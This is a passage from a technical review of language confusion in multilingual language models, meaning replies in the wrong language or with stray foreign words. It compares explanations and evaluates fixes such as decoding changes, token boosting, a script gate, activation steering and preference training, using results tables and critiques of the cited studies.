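| Highest total importance | 67.1 | 50.3 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 33.3 |
| Largest drop in importance after multilingual tuning | 77.8 | 89.4 | 80.8 | 50.0 | 40.3 |

The first method changed almost nothing, so the benefit depends on which 100 neurons are switched off. The third method worked best on average, perhaps because it spares neurons that the multilingual version still relies on for meaning. But it worked poorly for Japanese and Korean, where at least half of the lines were still in the wrong language.

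Accuracy on other tasks fell only slightly, from 46.4 to 44.9 percent on a multilingual test of logical inference and from 98.4 to 98.2 percent on sentiment classification. When the researchers chose neurons using one set of prompts and tested them on another, the share of lines in the right language still rose from 39.9 to 74.3 percent, so the neurons are not specific to the prompts used to choose them.

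This experiment is strong evidence that the late neurons contribute to the error, but it doesn't show that the error starts there. These neurons may be raising the probability of English tokens in response to a faulty signal from earlier layers, and silencing them would reduce the error even if it started earlier. English-centred tuning is a likely source of their influence, since further tuning on many languages removed most of it.

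Nie and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model, and only with prompts in the language of the expected answer. They measured whole lines, not stray words. Both the layer analysis and the neuron edits require access to a model's internal values, so outside researchers cannot repeat them on commercial models such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5.

### Token Activation Rate

Another approach looks for the cause in the vocabulary. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may have thousands of whole words for English but little more than fragments for Khmer. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, measure how much of the vocabulary a language uses, and call this the Token Activation Rate (TAR):

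TAR = distinct tokens in a sample of the language / tokens in the whole vocabulary

The Qwen3-4B-Instruct tokenizer used 2,469 different tokens to split 3,000 Arabic sentences, or 1.63 percent of its vocabulary of 151,669. This share was particularly low for Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew in nearly every model tested.

The calculation needs only the tokenizer and some text, so despite its name, the rate doesn't measure activity in the model. Qian and Scherrer use it as a proxy for each language's share of the training data, which most developers do not disclose. They checked this on two models with published figures, using ten languages for each. The rank correlation between TAR and training share was 0.77 for Bloomz and 0.67 for EuroLLM. The match is loose in places. In Bloomz, Portuguese had a higher rate than English, although Portuguese made up 5 percent of the training data and English 30 percent.

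To see whether the rate was related to translation quality, they added the source and target languages' rates for each of 22 language pairs and compared the totals with COMET scores. The correlations were positive for every model, from 0.32 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in chat mode to 0.72 for Llama-3.2-3B, so languages that use more of the vocabulary tend to get better translations.

This has a plausible explanation. Harrasse and colleagues found that their models' tokenizer often split Arabic words into small pieces, even though they had built it from equal amounts of each language. The first few layers then had to reassemble the words before the model could do much with their meaning. But a language with a low rate usually also has less training data and often differs more from English in grammar, either of which could also lower the score. Qian and Scherrer describe their result only as a correlation.

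The inference from poor translation to wrong-language output is even weaker. COMET scores barely drop for some translations in the wrong language, so a link with COMET scores doesn't establish a link with off-target rates. Qian and Scherrer also used the prompt that produced the least wrong-language output and extra text, which left fewer of these errors to explain.

A fixed property of the vocabulary also can't explain why a failure disappears when the vocabulary stays the same. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 share a tokenizer, so any Korean text has the same rate in both, yet only Llama 3 failed the benchmark's Korean prompts. LLaMA-2-13B went from almost no usable Russian to reasonable translations when Xu and colleagues changed the prompt. A low rate may make a language harder to write well, but something else must determine whether the model writes in it at all.

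### Which explanation fits which failure?

| Explanation | Whole response in the wrong language | Stray word | Tested by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw from a flat distribution | Only if a chance first word sets the language | Yes, when a suitable word ranks first | Yes, by changing the sampling settings |
| Failed conversion in the last layers | Yes, in Llama3-8B | Plausible, but not measured separately | Yes, by replacing tokens and switching off neurons |
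| English-leaning middle layers | Predicts a switch to English, but not when | Same | Partly, by adding or blending vectors |
| Weak conversion into languages with little data | Possible, but the measure also counts wrong words in the right language | Same | No |
| Low Token Activation Rate | No | No direct evidence | No |

The first two explanations are compatible. If the late layers only partly convert an answer into the requested language, words from two languages get similar scores and sampling determines which one appears. Command R's stray English words fit this description. If the conversion fails completely, the wrong language ranks first and sampling hardly matters, which fits Llama 3's English answers. Qwen3-8B seems to have had both problems.

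A chance error can also grow into a larger one. Three of the confused Command R responses had whole lines in English, each starting from a single switch. A study that counts lines or responses can therefore mistake an unlucky draw for a deep fault, unless it also records how the candidate tokens ranked at the confusion point.

Middle layers that lean toward English can't explain every failure, because some recent models make the opposite mistake. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro answered Oh and colleagues' English questions in Korean, they misidentified the language the user wanted.

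The studies of intermediate layers hardly examine how a model infers which language to answer in. Their prompts either name the target language or are written entirely in it, so the model has little to infer. A useful experiment would be to give a model questions that mix Korean and English, find the layer where the expected language first becomes detectable, and change the language features there. If the answer switched to English without losing its content, the fault would lie in how the model infers the language, not in how it converts the answer into that language.

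## Which fixes work without retraining the model?

Most developers can't retrain the model they use, but they can change the prompt or the way the software picks tokens. If they run the model themselves, they can also alter its internal vectors while it generates text. The simplest prompt changes, such as writing the template in the target language or asking for only the translation, take almost no effort. Adding worked examples takes more effort and can make the problem worse.

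### Worked examples

Marchisio and colleagues tested adding examples to the prompt on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Cohere's Command R. They chose five English questions with answers and machine-translated them. One cross-lingual example asks in English how to choose a cheese, requests the answer in French, and gives a French answer. The examples were never in the language the test prompt required, so they could show the model what to do but not which language to write.

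The table gives the line-level pass rate (LPR), the percentage of responses with every line in the right language.

| Model and prompt | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Command R base, prompt alone | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| Command R base, question-and-answer template | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| Command R base, template and one example | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Command R base, template and five examples | 99.0 | 95.0 |
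| Command R, no example | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| Command R, one example | 68.3 | 82.9 |

A single example nearly solved the base model's cross-lingual problem, apparently because the model then treated "Reply in Arabic" as an instruction to follow. The tuned model also improved on cross-lingual prompts, especially difficult ones. On the longest complex prompts, its pass rate rose from 38 to 68 percent.

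But the same kind of example lowered the tuned model's score by 30 points on monolingual prompts. The model passed only 5.5 percent of English prompts and 17 percent of Chinese ones, while French and Vietnamese stayed above 97 percent. Marchisio and colleagues conclude that the model has difficulty with examples in other languages. It may have treated the example's language as the language of the conversation. An example in the user's language might avoid this, but they didn't test one.

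Other models benefit less. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* reports results with five examples on the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts. It uses "LPR" for the percentage of individual lines in the right language, so its figures are not comparable with those in the table above. LPR rose from 91 to 94 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, stayed at 92 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B, and fell from 82 to 76 percent for Gemma 2 2B.

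Examples are even less effective against stray words. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a prompt that explained language confusion and showed a Korean sentence containing the English word "yard" and its correction. The share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5 to 4.2 percent. This is unsurprising, since a model that inserts a stray character halfway through a Korean sentence has usually identified the requested language.

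### Temperature and nucleus size

If a stray word comes from sampling an unlikely token, a lower temperature should help. Marchisio and colleagues varied the temperature for Command R and kept the nucleus threshold at 0.75. The table shows LPR and the word-level pass rate (WPR), which they measured for six languages with non-Latin scripts.

| Temperature | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
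|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 98.8 | 68.1 |
| 0.3 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 98.6 | 68.1 |
| 0.5 | 96.4 | 94.2 | 98.7 | 67.9 |
| 0.7 | 94.2 | 94.6 | 98.9 | 67.9 |
| 1.0 | 86.5 | 80.1 | 96.8 | 64.0 |

The paper's text gives 83.5 percent for monolingual WPR at temperature 1, but the six language scores in its table average 86.5 percent. Japanese and Chinese scored lowest at this setting, at about 75 percent each, compared with 96 percent for Arabic.

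Most of the damage occurs as temperature rises from 0.7 to 1. Differences at lower temperatures may be largely chance, because monolingual WPR varied from 95.1 to 96.5 percent across five repeated runs of Command R. Reducing the nucleus threshold from 0.75 to 0.1 raised WPR by only about one percentage point.

Temperature has little effect on whole lines in the wrong language. Cross-lingual LPR was 68 percent at every setting up to 0.7, so nearly a third of responses failed even when the software always chose the top-ranked token. That setting reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of stray Chinese and Japanese characters only from 4.5 to 4.2 percent, because the model often ranks the wrong-language token first.

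A very low temperature also tends to make text repetitive. Developers who already use a moderate temperature therefore have little to gain by lowering it further, but lowering it from 1 could remove many stray words.

### Beam search

Committing to one token at a time can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search instead extends several partial outputs by one token each and keeps the most probable ones. The beam size is the number it keeps. Marchisio and colleagues tried sizes from 1 to 10 with Command R.

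| Beam size | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 99.0 | 74.1 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 95.4 | 99.0 | 72.2 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 70.3 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 98.5 | 68.4 |

Larger beams reduced stray words but made more cross-lingual responses fail at line level. The pass rate fell most for languages outside the Indo-European family, from 73.9 to 65.6 percent. This may be because a sentence that suddenly changes language is improbable as a whole, so beam search avoids it, while a fluent answer entirely in English can be very probable.

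Cross-lingual LPR fell as beam size increased, which suggests that beam search is a poor choice for cross-lingual requests. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that it may be an effective way to lessen language confusion, partly because its best cross-lingual LPR (74.1 percent) was higher than the best from sampling (68.2 percent). This comparison is misleading because the 74.1 percent comes from a beam size of 1, which always chooses the top-ranked token. A temperature of 0 does the same, but it scored 68.1 percent in the sampling experiment. Repeated runs differed by less than a point, so some unreported difference in set-up probably caused the gap.

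### Subtracting the wrong language

Temperature and beam search treat all languages alike. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, instead penalise tokens that the model would favour if someone had requested the wrong language. For a translation into German, the model calculates the token probabilities twice at each step, once with a request for German and once with a request for English. The score of a token t is then:

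Score(t) = P(t, German requested) − λ × P(t, English requested)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.40 when the request is for German and 0.90 when it is for English, while the probabilities for "Der" are 0.30 and 0.02. Without a penalty, the model would start in English. With λ = 0.3, "The" scores 0.40 − 0.27 = 0.13 and "Der" scores 0.294, so the model starts in German. With λ = 0.1, "The" would still score higher, at 0.31 to 0.298.

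The main tests used M2M-100 and SMaLL-100, two conventional translation networks that receive the target language as a tag. Sennrich and colleagues subtracted the probabilities for both English and the source language, each with a weight of 0.1. To suppress text unrelated to the source, they combined this with source-contrastive decoding, which subtracts the probability a token would have if the source were a different, randomly chosen sentence. The table shows how many of the 57,684 translations, across 57 language directions, were off-target.

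| Decoding method | M2M-100, in English | M2M-100, in source language | SMaLL-100, in English | SMaLL-100, in source language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 260 | 55 | 54 | 63 |
| Source-contrastive | 375 | 47 | 78 | 70 |
| Source- and language-contrastive | 88 | 28 | 16 | 21 |

Combining the source contrast with the language contrast cut off-target output by about two thirds in both networks. The source contrast alone increased the amount of English, so the language contrast must have caused the improvement. But the problem was rare to begin with, affecting only about 0.5 percent of M2M-100's translations. For translation between English and German or French, where neither network had serious failures, the combination lowered BLEU by about a point, mostly because of the source contrast.

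The researchers also tried the method on Llama 2 Chat, which often returned English when asked to translate English into German. Adding a worked example improved the translations but did not prevent the English output, so they added a contrasting prompt that told the model to "translate" the English text into English. Off-target output generally became rarer as λ increased, and translation quality improved until λ exceeded 0.7. Results for French were similar. This was a small demonstration on outdated models, but the method doesn't depend on anything specific to Llama 2.

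The formula should leave most names unchanged. If "iPhone" has a probability of 0.95 under both requests, it still scores 0.475 with λ = 0.5, far above any alternative. But when the model is undecided between an English technical term and a German one, the penalty favours the German term, even if German speakers normally use the English one. Sennrich and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

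### Why some tokens start with an advantage

The gate that Zhang and colleagues designed begins with a bias in the model's output layer. A token's score, the product of the final internal vector h and the token's output vector e, depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them:

Score = h · e = |h| × |e| × cos(angle between h and e)

The length of h is the same for every token at a given step, so a token with a long output vector can outscore one whose vector is more closely aligned with h. For example, if a Thai token's vector has a cosine of 0.30 with h and a length of 1.0, and an English token's has a cosine of 0.27 and a length of 1.2, the English token scores higher, at 0.324 to 0.300 (taking |h| as 1).

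Zhang and colleagues checked which tokens have the longest vectors. The table shows the percentage of each group's tokens whose vectors are among the longest 5 percent in the vocabulary. If vector length were unrelated to language, every figure would be about 5 percent.

| Model | Latin script | Chinese and Japanese | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 7.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
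| Qwen3-30B | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 10.7 | 0.1 |

Tokens from other scripts, such as Arabic, Thai and Korean, are at a disadvantage in every model. Dividing each score by the length of the token's vector removes this bias. In one example from Qwen3-8B, this pushed all the wrong-language tokens out of the top ten.

The bias can't explain switches between Chinese and English in Qwen3, where tokens in both languages tend to have long vectors, or confusion between two languages with short vectors. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the corrected scores only to train the gate and leave the model's own scores unchanged during generation.

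### The Language Confusion Gate

The gate is a small two-layer network that predicts which scripts may appear next. The International Conference on Learning Representations published the work in 2026. Zhang and colleagues first sort the vocabulary into Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. They then train the gate without human labels:

1. The language model, which stays unchanged, processes a text and scores every possible next token.
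2. The software divides each score by the length of the token's output vector and keeps the highest-ranked candidates.
3. It notes which of the four groups appear among those candidates.
4. The gate learns to predict these groups from the model's final internal vector.

The training data consisted of about 78,000 texts in more than 200 languages. While the model writes, the software removes any candidate token whose group the gate rules out. It never removes symbols or tokens from the "everything else" group, because Zhang and colleagues think those scripts very rarely intrude into a widely used language. It always permits the script of the preceding word, and it ignores the gate when none of the model's most probable tokens belong to an allowed group.

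The main test used sentences whose reference translations, in languages such as Arabic, Korean and Thai, contain no Latin letters. The table shows the percentage of translations with at least one stray character, before and after adding the gate.

| Model | Chinese or Japanese, before | After | Latin, before | After | BLEU, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
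| Qwen3-8B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 12.1 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 16.9 | 17.1 |

The gate removed most errors from the two Qwen models but only half of Gemma's, which were already rare. A gate trained on scores that weren't corrected for vector length left Latin letters in 5.7 percent of Llama's translations, about twice as many as the corrected gate did. Without a gate, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Chat each had stray Latin letters in less than 1 percent of translations, so the benefit for leading models may be small.

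The gate had little or no effect on other abilities. Accuracy on a multilingual knowledge test changed by less than 1 point in each model. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about programming problems posed in Arabic and Hebrew, the gate cut its rate of stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 1.50 to 0.06 percent. But the share of problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 67.9 to 67.2 percent, and the share solved within ten attempts fell by 2 points.

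Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the gate blocks foreign words that belong in the text. In Qwen3-8B translations whose English words human annotators had judged natural, the gate would have allowed 86.7 percent of the switches to English and blocked the rest. On sentences whose reference translations could contain Latin letters, the gate reduced the share of Qwen3-8B's translations that used them from 46 to 26 percent. Human references used them in 38 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 percent. The researchers consider the gated model more cautious but still able to mix languages when necessary. A developer whose users write about software might find it too cautious.

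The gate can remove some stray words, but it can't fix a whole answer in the wrong language. It works by script, so it can't remove an English word from a Spanish answer or a Russian word from an Arabic one. It also always permits the preceding script, so it can't correct a reply to a Korean prompt once the model has begun writing in English.

### Boosting tokens from the target language

A simpler approach is to raise the scores of all tokens in the target language. Ukarapol, Sarapat and Chukamphaeng (2026), in *Language-Aware Token Boosting*, select these tokens by their characters and also include numbers, special characters and the token that ends a response. The software then adds a constant α to each of their scores:

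New score = old score + α

This multiplies a selected token's odds against the unselected ones by e^α. With their setting of α = 5, the factor is about 148. If the model gives Thai tokens a total probability of 10 percent and English tokens 90 percent, boosting raises the Thai share to about 94 percent.

The adaptive version compares the probability of the most likely target-language token with that of the most likely other token. If they differ by less than 0.8, it adds 1,000 to the scores of target-language tokens, which effectively bans all others. Otherwise it leaves the scores alone. If the target language is Thai, an English token with a probability of 0.90 would survive against a Thai token with 0.05, but one with 0.75 against 0.20 would not. This protects names that the model gives a very high probability, but it also protects errors that get one.

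Ukarapol and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct summarise up to 1,000 news articles in each of eight languages, at a temperature of 1 and without nucleus sampling. Each prompt was in the same language as the article. The table shows the percentage of summaries in the wrong language for six of these languages.

| Language | Language not named | Language named in prompt | Fixed boost | Adaptive boost |
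|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 98.3 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese | 98.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| French | 40.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Hindi | 98.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Korean | 99.6 | 27.3 | 10.4 | 11.5 |
| Russian | 92.5 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Naming the language in the prompt removed most of the errors before any boosting. Boosting then removed nearly all the rest, except in Korean. It made no real difference for French, because French and English share most of their letters, so the method can't boost one without the other.

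Ukarapol and colleagues argue that boosting should not affect the quality of the text, because the formula preserves the relative probabilities of the boosted tokens. But boosting can still change which language the next token comes from, and every later token depends on that choice. In their tests, Qwen3-4B produced no summaries in the wrong language even without boosting, and in most languages boosting changed its scores only slightly. In Hindi, however, its ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a human summary, fell from 21.8 to 16.6 with the fixed boost and to 18.4 with the adaptive one. These results contradict the researchers' report of no loss for this model. Boosting seems best reserved for models that otherwise respond in the wrong language.

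A strong fixed boost also alters legitimate foreign words. In a Thai summary about human trafficking, it made the model spell English terms in Thai letters. The adaptive version kept them in English, including UNODC, the abbreviation for a United Nations office. Neither version suits requests for code if the boost stays on throughout the answer, because a Thai or Arabic boost would suppress the Latin letters that make up most code.

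### Steering with a language vector

The methods described so far act on token scores after the model has computed them. Steering changes the computation by adding a vector to the model's internal vectors, or activations, as it processes each token. Switching off neurons, which worked for Llama3-8B, also changes the computation.

An early version for language confusion is language steering at inference (LSI), which Yunfan and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, LSI first trains a classifier to find the entries of the internal vectors that best identify each language. It then compares those entries when the prompt contains an example in the target language and when it contains only the instruction. The average difference is the language vector r, and during writing the software adds it to the internal vector h with a strength of γ:

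New h = h + γ × r

ReCoVeR calculates its vectors from the same sentences in many languages. At each layer, it averages the model's internal vectors over all the text in one language. It then subtracts the average over all languages, which represents the shared content, to leave what is specific to that language. For example, if the averages were (3, 1) for German, (1, 3) for French and (2, 2) for English, the overall average would be (2, 2), so the German vector would be (1, −1) and the French vector (−1, 1).

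When the prompt and the answer should be in different languages, ReCoVeR steers towards one and away from the other:

New h = h + α × (r_target − r_source) / |r_target − r_source|

The division gives the added vector a length of α, whichever languages are involved. A second version, ReCoVeR+, also trains a small add-on network on 4,400 prompts with answers, without changing the model.

The researchers tested these methods on questions in several languages. In the cross-lingual part, none of the prompts were in English, and each began or ended with an instruction to answer in a different language. In one example, a German prompt asked which star is closest to Earth and requested the answer in French. Llama 3.1 replied in German that it was Proxima Centauri. With steering, it correctly named the Sun in French, though the sentence was ungrammatical.

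The table gives percentages. An answer counted as correct only if it was also in the expected language.

| Model and method | Monolingual, correct answers | Cross-lingual, lines in the right language | Cross-lingual, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 33.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with LSI | 52.8 | 33.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ReCoVeR | 61.3 | 93.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with ReCoVeR+ | 62.1 | 91.4 | 40.6 |
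| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61.8 | 58.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with LSI | 51.0 | 53.4 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with ReCoVeR | 62.7 | 88.1 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with ReCoVeR+ | 66.5 | 90.9 | 32.3 |

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B had 91 percent of its lines in the right language on the cross-lingual prompts of the Language Confusion Benchmark, which are all in English, but only 33 percent here. It tended to answer in the language of the question, a weakness that English prompts hide. LSI didn't help because its vectors counteract a preference for English, while ReCoVeR also steers away from the prompt's language.

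Steering restored the language much better than it restored the answers. ReCoVeR put 94 percent of Llama's lines in the right language, but only a quarter of its answers were correct. On monolingual questions, where Llama rarely used the wrong language, ReCoVeR lowered its accuracy by 3 points. Scores on a separate multiple-choice test changed by at most 0.4 points, but the model had to output only the letter of its choice, so that test can't detect damage to its writing.

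### Where and how strongly to steer

Steering can fail if it pushes the model's internal vectors into a region the model doesn't normally use. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (2026) explains that the vectors might then be right for the desired language but degraded in other respects. Many methods therefore limit the change to a few layers or neurons. The ReCoVeR paper draws nearly the opposite lesson from LSI, suggesting that LSI loses accuracy because it changes only some entries of each vector, producing combinations that later layers can't use. No decisive test supports either explanation.

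Researchers also disagree about which layers to steer. *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* predicts that later layers will work best, since they hold most of the information about the output language. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues for layers that balance what languages have in common against what distinguishes them. In Qwen 2.5, ReCoVeR worked best when it steered every layer, and leaving out layer 1 or 2 did the most harm. ReCoVeR also changes the vectors of the prompt, so early steering may affect how the model processes the request as well as how it generates the answer.

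More complex methods are not necessarily better. *LangFIR* (2026) reports that a simple difference between average vectors consistently beat more complex methods on CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for language steering. *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses a statistical technique to extract its vectors, but needs only one vector addition during generation.

Adjusting the steering strength as the model writes may be a more useful refinement. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) train small gates that set the strength according to the model's current internal state. Across many languages and several models, this worked better than constant steering and four other methods, including prompting. It also preserved more general knowledge than constant steering did.

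Varying the steering strength could also help with names and code, because constant steering is as strong inside a program as in ordinary prose. The ReCoVeR tests don't show how often steering suppresses legitimate foreign words. The share of words in the expected script stayed the same or rose in those tests, but that measure would also improve if steering removed English names that belonged in the text.

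### Choosing a fix

The best fix depends partly on how much access the developer has to the model. The table also shows which methods require identifying the target language in advance.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost | Must know the target language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Prompt | Longer prompts | No, but a mismatched example can do harm |
| Lower temperature | Sampling settings | None in computing, but less varied text | No |
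| Beam search | Control of decoding | Several partial outputs at once | No |
| Language-contrastive decoding | All token probabilities | Another model calculation per contrasted language at each step | Yes |
| Language Confusion Gate | Token scores and final internal vector | Up to 12 hours of training on two A100 processors, then very little | No |
| Token boosting | Token scores | None measurable if fixed; 27 percent lower speed if adaptive | Yes |
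| Language-vector steering | Internal vectors at the steered layers | Translated texts to calculate the vectors, then simple additions | Yes |

When developers can control a commercial model only through prompts and sampling settings, the obvious first step is to name the language explicitly. With an open model, they can use the gate for stray characters from another script and steering for whole answers in the wrong language, even when the two languages share an alphabet.

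A translation app can take the target language from a menu, but a general chatbot often has to infer it from the prompt. If the chatbot mistakes an English question with a few Korean nouns for a request for Korean, steering or boosting will only make the answer more consistently Korean. The gate doesn't solve this either, because it learns from the model's own predictions.

Controlling the language also does nothing about task drift, since a translator can answer a question in the requested language instead of translating it.

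## Which changes in training help, and what do they cost?

Prompts, sampling settings and steering have to correct the same tendency in every answer. Further training could remove the tendency, but can also introduce it. Marchisio and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models on prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The table gives the line-level pass rate (LPR) in percent.

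| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7 | 12.1 |
| Command R | 85.9 | 99.6 |
| Command R+ | 78.4 | 99.2 |

A base model passes this test if it writes anything in the right language, even if it writes more questions instead of answering. The scores therefore show that the Llama base models could write these languages before tuning, but not that they were better assistants than the tuned versions. In Korean, the two Llama models passed on 99 to 100 percent of prompts before tuning and on none afterwards.

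### English-only and multilingual tuning

Marchisio and colleagues suspected that Meta had tuned the Llama models mostly on English. To test the effect of such tuning, they tuned the base version of Command R, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce good answers, and then with preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers.

One version of the model received only English data. The other received 10 percent multilingual data in the first stage, most of it machine-translated, and 50 percent in the second. The table also shows the word-level pass rate (WPR), which is calculated only on responses that pass at line level.

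| Training | Monolingual LPR | Cross-lingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual WPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.2 | 1.1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| English SFT | 77.8 | 78.3 | 96.2 | 91.7 |
| English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 85.7 | 90.9 | 87.4 |
| Multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 78.2 | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| Multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 89.4 | 93.4 | 86.9 |

A small amount of multilingual data nearly eliminated wrong-language lines when the prompt and answer were in the same language, but it made no difference to cross-lingual LPR after the first stage. Marchisio and colleagues suggest this is because the cross-lingual prompts are all in English, so the model mainly has to learn to follow English instructions such as "Reply in French".

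Stray words became more common with both kinds of data, and preference tuning made them even more common. A developer who checked only whole lines would see the multilingual version improve at both stages and miss the rise in stray words.

English-only tuning lowered Command R's monolingual LPR by 12 points in total, far less than the drop of more than 80 points in the Llama models. It can therefore explain why Llama's LPR fell, but perhaps not why it fell so far. Llama's base models may have had a stronger bias toward English, or Meta's tuning may have been more extensive.

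### Preference training against confused answers

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for the right answer without directly penalising one in the wrong language. *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* proposes that this missing penalty causes language confusion. To test this, the researchers first measured the loss on Korean and mixed-language answers during the initial training of two model families, SmolLM2 and OLMo2. A lower loss means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. Both losses fell steadily, so the models were not learning to disfavour mixed-language answers.

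The researchers then added a penalty with an existing method called odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Each training example has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The objective is:

Loss = SFT loss on the chosen answer + β × log(1 + odds(rejected) / odds(chosen))

The odds are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. β was 0.1. Suppose P is 0.6 for a Korean answer and 0.5 for the English one. The odds are 1.5 and 1, so their ratio is 1.5 and the logarithm is log(1 + 1/1.5), or 0.51. If training lowers P for the English answer to 0.1, the logarithm falls to 0.07. The first part of the loss trains the model to write the Korean answer, and the second trains it to prefer that answer to the English one.

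The training set had about 10,000 Korean prompts. For one that asks for travel tips, the chosen answer is in Korean and the rejected answer gives the same advice in English. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with SFT alone and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers but has no separate term for reproducing the chosen one.

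The table shows the percentage of responses that were almost entirely Korean. A response counted if more than 90 percent of its sentences were at least 90 percent Korean.

| Model and temperature | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B, 0.7 | 92.6 | 99.8 | 92.3 | 99.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, 1.2 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 90.5 | 99.9 |
| OLMo2-7B, 0.7 | 71.2 | 99.7 | 92.7 | 99.7 |
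| OLMo2-7B, 1.2 | 0.5 | 96.8 | 52.1 | 96.8 |

ORPO worked very well, but so did SFT, which has no penalty for the rejected answer. Training on good Korean answers was therefore enough, which is strong evidence against the researchers' explanation, at least for these two models. ORPO produced the largest gap in loss between Korean and mixed answers, but this gap made almost no difference to what the models wrote. The weaker DPO results are hard to interpret because the DPO runs used a different optimizer and batch size.

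Neither SFT nor ORPO significantly lowered scores on a Korean multiple-choice test of general knowledge and vocabulary. The evaluation did not include harder reasoning tests because the models were small, so it could have missed a loss of reasoning ability.

### Token-Level Policy Optimization

DPO and ORPO compare whole answers. If a 300-word Korean answer contains one Ukrainian word, training against that answer also discourages the other 299 words. In April 2026, researchers at the Korean IT company Samsung SDS proposed a method that trains only on the token where the error begins. *TLPO* describes this method, Token-Level Policy Optimization, which works as follows:

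1. The model answers a training prompt. Software checks the script of every character and discards the answer if it finds no unwanted language.
2. If it does find one, it locates the confusion point.
3. It takes the 16 tokens that the model considered most probable at that position.
4. It continues the text after each candidate by three tokens, because a tokenizer may split one character into several tokens. It then checks whether the candidate leads to an unwanted language and assigns a reward.
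5. It computes how strongly to encourage or discourage each candidate, and adjusts the model. A penalty keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones.

The number in the last step is called the advantage. For a candidate with probability p and reward R, it is:

Advantage = p × (R − μ) / Z

μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the advantages so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose the candidates are two Korean tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 and a Ukrainian token with a probability of 0.3. If the reward is 1 for a Korean token and 0 for a Ukrainian one, μ is 0.7. The advantages are 0.36 and 0.14 for the Korean tokens and −0.5 for the Ukrainian one. The more probable Korean token gets the larger boost, which helps preserve the model's original ranking of the two.

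The effect also spreads to tokens outside the training set. In a test with eight candidates, three of them in an unwanted language, the probabilities of other unwanted tokens fell too. This fits Harrasse and colleagues' evidence that models have internal features for whole languages.

The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B, in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. In the main experiment, they ignored English words and penalised only other languages. The table gives averages over all four models and languages. Accuracy covers ten sets of questions on mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions.

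| Training | Responses free of unwanted languages (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 58.4 |
| SFT | 99.1 | 50.7 |
| DPO | 98.3 | 55.9 |
| ORPO | 97.3 | 55.1 |
| Token-Level Policy Optimization | 99.2 | 58.1 |

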